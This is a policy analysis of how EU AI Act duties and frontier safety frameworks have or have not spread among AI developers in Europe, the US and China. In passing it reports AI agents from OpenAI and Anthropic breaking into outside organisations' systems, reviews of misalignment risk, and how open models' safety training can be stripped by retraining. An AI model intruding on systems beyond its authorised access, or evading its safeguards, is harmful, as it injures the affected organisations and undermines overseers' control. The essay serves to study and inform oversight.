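The EU has a second voluntary code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, just before the legal duty began, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. Meta, which objected to the first code, has signed this one, so it evidently does not object to signing codes in general.

Some signatories on this list seem closer to voluntary adoption. Two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, signed through their offices in Belgrade, Podgorica, Sarajevo and Skopje, and McCann also signed through its Tirana office. None of these cities is in the EU. Sister offices in Ljubljana and Zagreb, which are in the EU, also signed.

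Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found a similar pattern for privacy, where firms with European offices gave Americans more protection. A network that has prepared a labelling policy for Zagreb can easily send it to Belgrade. But the Belgrade office may also make advertisements for EU clients, which could bring it under the Act. All five countries also hope to join the EU, which would require them to adopt its laws. And an office that has signed may still not label advertisements that only Serbians will see.

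The code also lets companies make commitments that the marking duty does not require of them. That duty applies to providers of AI systems, such as image generators, but developers of underlying models and sellers of marking tools may sign the same section of the code. The sellers have an obvious commercial reason to do so.

### The first months of enforcement

Signatures matter more if someone checks the conduct behind them, and the AI Office has begun by asking questions.

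The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the August requests in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can then be fined for not answering.

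The Commission took a sharper tone after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

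In November, the Commission sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

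The letter also points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Martino Lena (2026) makes a related criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Two companies could therefore give the AI Office equally complete answers after doing very different amounts of testing.

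If a developer responds to the AI Office by protecting its model better against theft, everyone benefits, because there is usually only one model to steal. But a developer could assign more staff to watch for misuse by European customers without changing how it monitors American ones. A good test of voluntary adoption is therefore whether the Commission's questions lead developers to improve monitoring in the United States too, although the answers go to the Commission and not to the public.

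### The training-data summaries

Since August 2025, the Act has required anyone who releases a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data, using a template from the AI Office. Because these summaries are public, outsiders can judge compliance.

The template sorts data by source and covers every stage of development, from the first training run to later adjustments to the model's behaviour. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank Open Future, which had proposed its own template, welcomed this coverage but criticised the AI Office for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for the size and composition of data sets. Developers also have to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. MLex reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the scope of this requirement was unclear.

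Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five training data summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including one from Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary by March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish one began.

Some large developers had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the document Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, which names general types of data, such as material from Google's business operations and AI-generated text. A newspaper could not tell from such a list whether Google had used its articles. Open Future concluded that major providers were failing to meet even the template's weakened standard.

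Small teams managed to write the summary, so the work involved cannot have been the main obstacle. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the large companies were taking advantage of the year in which the AI Office could not punish them, and disclosing as little as possible to competitors and the public. A detailed summary could also help copyright holders sue. Google and OpenAI had both signed the Code by then, but without adopting the practice that should accompany a signature.

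It is less clear whether enforcement has changed this. In late August 2026, Euractiv reported that many developers had still provided only brief information or none. Virkkunen said that the companies receiving copyright questions had not published the form or had not answered earlier informal requests. More than 30 companies had therefore failed to do at least one of these when enforcement began. The formal requests make it risky to continue not responding, but a company could answer the Commission fully in private and still publish a poor summary.

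The public would not necessarily learn much about how developers work from better compliance. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what a data set contains leaves out the practices, standards and reasons behind it. For example, a summary might show that a developer used web pages in forty languages but not why it discarded half of them.

Nor would a complete summary from OpenAI be voluntary adoption, even though people in Texas could read it. A public web page reaches readers everywhere, so the company makes no separate decision to inform Texans. California also requires developers to publish summaries, and the first deadline was 1 January 2026. xAI is fighting that law in court. In November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to overturn a judge's refusal to block enforcement, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI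 companies to reveal their training data?*

Several of the world's richest developers did not publish a short document that the law required while nobody could fine them for omitting it. They are therefore unlikely to make similar disclosures where no law requires them.

Smaller developers behaved differently. The highest grades went to Apertus, a model from Swiss AI, a group of public research institutions outside the EU. The Act covers Apertus because people in the EU can download it, so Swiss AI was complying with a legal requirement, but it did so before any threat of punishment. It had less to lose by complying because it had built the model to be open and was not protecting a commercial secret.

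### Products that Europe gets late or not at all

A company can also respond to EU law by keeping a product out of Europe. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its new AI features from EU users, and it did not release them on iPhones in the EU until the end of March 2025. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models let anyone download and adapt them except people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans may still use products that someone else has built with the models.

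Both cases show how easily a company can treat Europe separately, even when the underlying model is the same. Apple only had to control which users could switch on a feature, and Meta to include a paragraph in its terms. But neither case is clear evidence about the AI Act, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, and Meta's complaints about European rules had begun with privacy law and its use of people's posts for training.

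Evidence on how often companies apply the Act where they do not have to is weak. An opinion piece published by the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that organises investment conferences, cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches. A third had removed features to comply with rules. These figures combine EU firms with British ones, and the Act does not apply to British firms' domestic business. Firms that want lighter regulation also have a reason to describe its effects as severe. The figure for delayed launches does not distinguish a delay of a week from one of a year.

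The same piece mentions a study in which nearly a third of the EU's AI start-ups believed that the high-risk rules covered their systems, although the Commission had expected far fewer to qualify. Firms that overestimate their duties may delay or withdraw products that the law would barely regulate. Clearer guidance could therefore lead firms to withhold fewer products without any change in the rules.

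The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* is more hopeful about the Act's influence. Some American firms responded to the EU's 2022 law on online content by redesigning only their European services. The article suggests the AI Act may spread further, because running a separate system for governing AI in each market could be too complex and risky. That argument is persuasive for internal procedures, such as who must approve a new AI tool, but much weaker for what customers see, which companies already vary by country.

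Outsiders also find it hard to learn which models a developer has kept out of Europe. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions of the models in question were available in the EU. Without that information, they cannot check whether a developer takes the same care with a model that EU law does not cover.

### A European measure used everywhere

Invisible marking of AI-generated content is the most promising example of a measure that spreads. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses two systems. One attaches a signed record of the file's origin, and the other, called SynthID, hides a watermark in the content itself. By August 2026, when the EU's marking duty began, OpenAI had extended both to audio and was planning to cover text.

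A developer has good reason to mark all users' files the same way. Someone in Dallas can generate a picture and send it to Munich, so a company that leaves American files unmarked cannot know which of them will end up in Europe. Using one setting for everyone also saves the work of deciding which users are European.

But the Act did not start this practice. OpenAI was already attaching origin records to images in 2024, two years before the duty applied. Other governments have made similar rules. China, for example, has required visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025. The extension to audio fits the EU's timetable better, though OpenAI might have made it anyway.

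Anyone could test whether OpenAI's marking extends beyond the EU by generating the same recording in Dallas and Munich and examining both files. If both were marked, OpenAI would be giving Americans a protection it could have switched off for them. To learn whether the EU was the reason, researchers would also need to know what the company had planned before the Act.

Another test is whether companies comply before the Act requires it. More than 230 companies have signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the Act before its duties apply, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The pledged actions include listing the AI systems a company uses and ensuring that people oversee them. When companies signed, they could expect many of these duties to bind them from August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems have since been postponed by up to sixteen months, so a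 company that keeps its pledge on those systems will be ahead of the law for that much longer than it planned. If many companies now put off the work until late 2027, they were mainly preparing for the deadline.

### How the evidence fares

The table applies the three tests for voluntary adoption to the main evidence.

| Evidence | No law required it? | Outside the EU? | Did practice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
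| Non-EU companies citing the Act | Unknown, since many sell in the EU | Headquarters only | Unknown |
| Signatures of the general-purpose Code | No, for models offered in the EU | Not shown | Hard for outsiders to see |
| Training-data summaries | No | Readable everywhere, without a separate decision | Not at several large developers by March 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes, where no local law applies | Probably | Yes, but it began before the duty |
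| AI Pact pledges | Yes, for duties not yet in force | Not shown | Unknown |

Content marking comes closest to being an example of companies applying the Act where they do not have to, but the EU may not have caused it. The Balkan advertising offices might be another example, if they label advertisements that only local audiences see.

The missing evidence means more for general-purpose models than for high-risk uses such as hiring software and credit scoring. It is too early to conclude much about high-risk uses, because those duties are not due until December 2027 and most companies have no reason to decide before then whether to apply them outside Europe. A company that gives job applicants in Texas the same protections as applicants in Germany might also never mention it in an annual report. Developers of general-purpose models, however, have had duties since August 2025 and have attracted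 constant attention from journalists and regulators. If one of them had taken a costly measure only because of the Act and then extended it to users outside Europe, it would have had every reason to publicize it.

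## How far have frontier safety practices spread among AI developers?

Many AI companies sell in Europe, so it is hard to tell whether they follow the AI Act by choice. The early frontier safety frameworks are clearer evidence of voluntary adoption, because no law required them. Companies developed this norm themselves and legislators later made part of it compulsory, whereas the GDPR began as law.

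### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explaining how the company would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model.

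Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. So at most twelve can have met the deadline ten months earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that one of these twelve, Elon Musk's company xAI, had only a draft until August 2025.

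METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, it was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

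Most of the twelve companies are American, but G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada published frameworks when no law in force at home required one. These three matter more for worldwide adoption because they show that such frameworks can spread beyond the country where they began.

### What became compulsory

California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns.

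New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers from January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has passed a comparable law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the technical expertise. The law also lets public bodies check what companies say about those precautions. The largest American developers must now have a framework by law, and nearly all of them already had one. Frameworks remain voluntary for smaller developers and for those that do no business in these states or the EU.

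The state laws still leave some practices voluntary for all developers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California does not require models to meet a safety standard before release or developers to hire an outside auditor. Another state law, SB 813, creates a class of approved auditors. Using one is optional, but developers have some incentive to do so because they can cite the audit if they are later sued.

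A 2024 bill that the governor vetoed would have gone further than SB 53, requiring annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. The state may restore some of these measures. In September 2026 the governor ordered agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory independent checks, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards that November.

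The penalties under SB 53 are modest. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to be required to have one. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

A company can also limit what the state may enforce by writing a second, weaker document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its more comprehensive Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, complained that the new document has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). If California can enforce only the compliance document, Anthropic could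 break a promise in its stricter policy without risking a fine.

### How the practice travelled

The summits are the best-documented way these practices have spread. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after the Seoul promise, several in the weeks before the Paris deadline. The timing suggests that some companies acted because they had been publicly named and given a deadline, though they may have wanted frameworks anyway.

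Outside specialists helped with the drafting. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their research, contributed to G42's framework. METR's *Published company policies* offers example frameworks and advice to any developer. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. These contacts are documented, but except in G42's case there is little evidence of which company took which idea from whom.

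The evidence that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, improves its members' safety practices is a correlation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their promises to the American government. The Forum's six members took the top six places. Amazon and Anthropic have committed to sharing information about threats through the Forum, so members may well learn from each other. But the members are also among the richest developers and were among the first to make the promises, which could also explain their scores.

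Government testing institutes gave officials direct contact with developers. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to let Britain's institute test models before release. Five months later, three of them had not yet provided pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More countries have since set up such institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but developers may not give them access to their models.

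People also move between these organisations. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California agency that receives incident reports. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Such people plausibly carry working habits with them, as compliance lawyers may have done for the GDPR, but nobody has traced a safety practice from one laboratory to another this way.

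Pressure from investors and customers is mostly conjecture. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one possible benefit of grading frameworks is that investors and firms building on a model could use the grades to judge their risks, but they don't report seeing this happen.

Amodei explains this spread as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a leading company can develop AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly published similar documents, which fits this account. If the race also improved the documents' content, the best provisions in each framework should have spread to the others.

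### What the frameworks promise

Frontier safety practices mostly haven't spread among AI developers. Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Each framework scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning it did not mention the practice. A definite commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

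The table shows their scores alongside the July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute, whose panel of seven experts also considered companies' conduct. A dash means the Index did not cover the company.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall safety grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
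| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The percentages are low partly because the grading standard draws on aviation, which has had decades to develop its methods. G42's third place warrants caution because SaferAI helped write the document it was grading. The scores also measure only the companies' written commitments.

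Comparing the companies with each other avoids the problem of choosing a standard. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best provision for every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%, and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%.

The gap in governance is especially significant because closing it requires no scientific breakthrough. G42 promises annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework, OpenAI has a standing group that reviews test results and advises its leaders, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously. Any developer could copy these arrangements now, but seven of the twelve frameworks do not provide for internal audits, and eight do not mention a senior officer responsible for risk.

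Some of the best provisions may be easy to promise. Companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Those companies may be more careful, but a company whose models are far from a dangerous threshold can also promise strict action at that threshold without expecting to take it.

### Did companies keep their promises?

AI companies made their oldest safety promises to the White House. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

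The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had had only five months. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero on security may have protected its models but kept its precautions secret so as not to help thieves, and the promises did not generally require companies to publish evidence. A high score may overstate the effect of the promises, because a company may already have been doing what it promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months what they have done to keep each promise, including what they changed because of it.

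xAI provides a clearer failure. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Its draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on hacking tests were above the draft's thresholds, and the final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out. xAI may have had other reasons to remove them, but a reader of the final version could not tell that a model had passed them.

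There is also evidence that practices have changed. Replying to Calvin in October 2026, Amodei listed steps that he said had cost Anthropic a good deal of business, including strong filters against help with biological weapons, delaying a model called Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, agrees that the steps were costly but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The filters are the best evidence that a framework can change conduct, because they affect customers' everyday use of the product. Anthropic might still have built them without a written policy, since it had seen worrying results in its own trials.

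### An outside review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has let METR review them. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low.

METR's October review covered the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This is a weak endorsement, since Anthropic is trying to increase those abilities. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently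 ruling out misalignment".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk had been low but disagreed about a threshold. The review found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had meanwhile changed that threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Better measurements can justify such changes, but Anthropic decides on the changes itself.

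Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. For the October review, METR saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal.

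Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot act as a real check because it is too small, its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and its staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. The criticism of METR's authority is sound, since it cannot stop a release, but its closeness to Anthropic did not prevent its reviews from contradicting the company on important points.

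None of the twelve company safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded committed the company to letting outside evaluators publish without interference. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on other leading companies to do the same.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company do less if its competitors do less. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond that from models competitors have already released. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an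 attack possible.

Each clause is reasonable for a single company, because blocking dangerous instructions in one chatbot protects few people if anyone can get them from another. But together the clauses can undo the norm. Suppose three developers all block detailed questions about pathogens, and a fourth, which never adopted a framework, releases an equally capable model without the block. One of the three can argue that its own block makes little difference and remove it. The other two then have an even stronger case for removing theirs, so the safeguard can disappear even though all three developers followed their policies.

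The Frontier Model Forum defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a good argument for coordination between companies, or for a law that binds them all. It also means that companies may not keep a safeguard that puts them at a disadvantage, even if most leading developers adopt it voluntarily.

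Companies have also made their policies vaguer. The second version of Google DeepMind's policy listed accelerated AI research as a danger and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the third refers only to "historical rates". The third version also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", although it covers more kinds of risk than the second. When xAI finalised its framework, it replaced many uses of "would" with "may" and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

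Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. METR lists four later versions of the policy. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its decision at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do for their changes. Amodei says the company needed flexibility and that its example influences other developers far more if it is at the frontier. By that reasoning, a company that paused alone would fall behind and lose its influence over the others.

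Critics reply that a commitment is worth little if a company drops it as the danger approaches. The Institute's reviewers accused the companies of loosening the standards they had set for themselves. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that developers now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The state laws do not fill this gap, because none requires a developer to pause.

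Amodei's defence also contains a tension. In a race to the top, a company shows its rivals that it can take a burdensome precaution and still succeed, but Anthropic doesn't show this by promising to pause only if others do too. The conditional promise might be more honest, though, if Anthropic would never have paused alone.

### The record against the six conditions

Voluntary programmes in other industries worked better when outsiders could measure the results, which is difficult with AI safety frameworks. Every framework scored below 25% on defining, in terms that outsiders could check, how much risk the company would accept, so a reader often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

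Auditors are not independent of the companies either. Anthropic chose its reviewer, METR, and set the terms, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system. Nobody checks the accuracy of METR's work by repeating it unannounced, and most developers have had no comparable review. There is also no good evidence that customers require developers to have a safety framework before buying from them.

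The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, and signatories that missed the deadline stayed on the list, just as companies that fell short had stayed in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Among staff, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has the clearest authority, because the officer and the chief executive together approve relevant training and release decisions. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend against a release, but the company's leaders can overrule the group, and the board can overrule the leaders.

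The threat of law has strengthened most since 2023. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, though it found that the documents still had "weak teeth". Legal pressure does not always produce a public document, as Mistral shows. The Paris-based company signed the EU's Code and came last in the Index. The Code requires developers of the most advanced models to give their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have an unpublished one.

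## Will Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models adopt these norms?

Companies in China face less pressure from the deadlines that led American developers to publish fuller frameworks. They now make the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chan's *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* names Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), DeepSeek and Z.ai among the firms that dominate open models.

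Chinese developers of open-weight models may have little to lose in Europe. A developer that sells online access to its model has European customers to keep, but it may earn nothing from a German firm that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. Better safety documents would not obviously attract more such users.

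Open release also removes most of the tools that frontier safety frameworks rely on. A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for misuse, block accounts and add filters after launch. Once it publishes the model's parameters, it can do none of this for copies that others run, and it cannot recall those copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Z.ai and the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, explains that the model's safety training is then the only protection left, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. A skilled team can remove this protection and republish the model for people who could not have removed it themselves.

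The guide therefore puts most of the work before release. A developer should test a copy deliberately retrained to do harm, since someone else may well make one. It should set a lower threshold for treating a model as dangerous than a company that keeps control of its model would. It should also filter dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never acquired, though they can still supply it themselves. A Chinese developer that copied a typical American framework without these changes would get little protection from it.

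### What Chinese law requires

Some of what Chinese developers do in the name of safety is required by Chinese law. They must register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public, keep its output within the state's limits on content and label AI-generated material. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in the industry still think mainly about practical matters such as registration, content rules and copyright in training data.

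China's binding rules cover severe risks much less. Its first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging risks from the most capable models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The newsletter also found that a new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law created no binding duties for developers. A Chinese company that tests whether its model could help someone make a pathogen is therefore probably doing more than the law requires.

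The July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute fit this division. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- for current harms, better than Meta's D-, but both received an F for assessing severe risks. The Institute's reviewers thought both companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

Export law may soon affect whether Chinese companies release their models openly. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Days later, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won't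 stop its AI from going global* (2026)). If the controls take effect, a company that keeps its parameters in China may be obeying export law rather than following a safety norm. The state's motive is also uncertain. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether the discussion of controls came from worry about unsafe AI or about leaking technology to rivals.

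### What companies and officials have promised

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was at first the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. The drafters had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 2025, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three (MLex, 2025). None of the three had published a framework by December 2025.

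Many more firms signed a Chinese text. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, which works under the state think tank CAICT, released safety commitments from 17 companies, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The signatories, which include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, promise to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more and support safety research (AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*).

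The Carnegie Endowment finds the language close to Seoul's, for example on attacking one's own models to find severe threats. But AGORA's summary mentions nothing like the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too risky. A revised version in July 2025 added a commitment to guard against risks from the most advanced models. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek was missing from that round.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to an American framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which companies are not required to follow. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI published it in July 2025 and released a second version a year later. Its "red lines" mark outcomes that nobody should accept, such as a model giving decisive help with a biological attack, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. It also covers hacking, mass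 manipulation and loss of control over AI.

The Chinese government first published its own AI safety framework in 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee TC260 wrote under the internet regulator's direction, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might develop faster than humans can control it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already reported growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

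This framework does not bind companies either, but they have reasons to follow it. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can judge companies by it and that following it may earn users' trust. Chinese firms may therefore feel more pressure to follow a guideline than the word "voluntary" suggests, especially if they have to register their next model with the regulator that issued it.

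### What tests and releases showed in 2026

Shanghai AI Laboratory also publishes tests for severe risks. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the framework to existing models, with Concordia AI running the biological and chemical tests. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covered five kinds of risk and added 17 harder hacking scenarios. The big commercial developers publish much less. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek failing grades for assessing severe risks and found no published safety framework from any of them.

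Outside evaluators have filled part of the gap. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, days before the company was due to release the model's parameters. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no active defenders, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

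K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test does not show how much better protected those models are. But the American developers can keep those safeguards on for the public. Moonshot has since released K3's parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In October AI Safety in China reported that Kimi was curbing offensive hacking, but limits on Moonshot's own service do not affect copies people have already downloaded.

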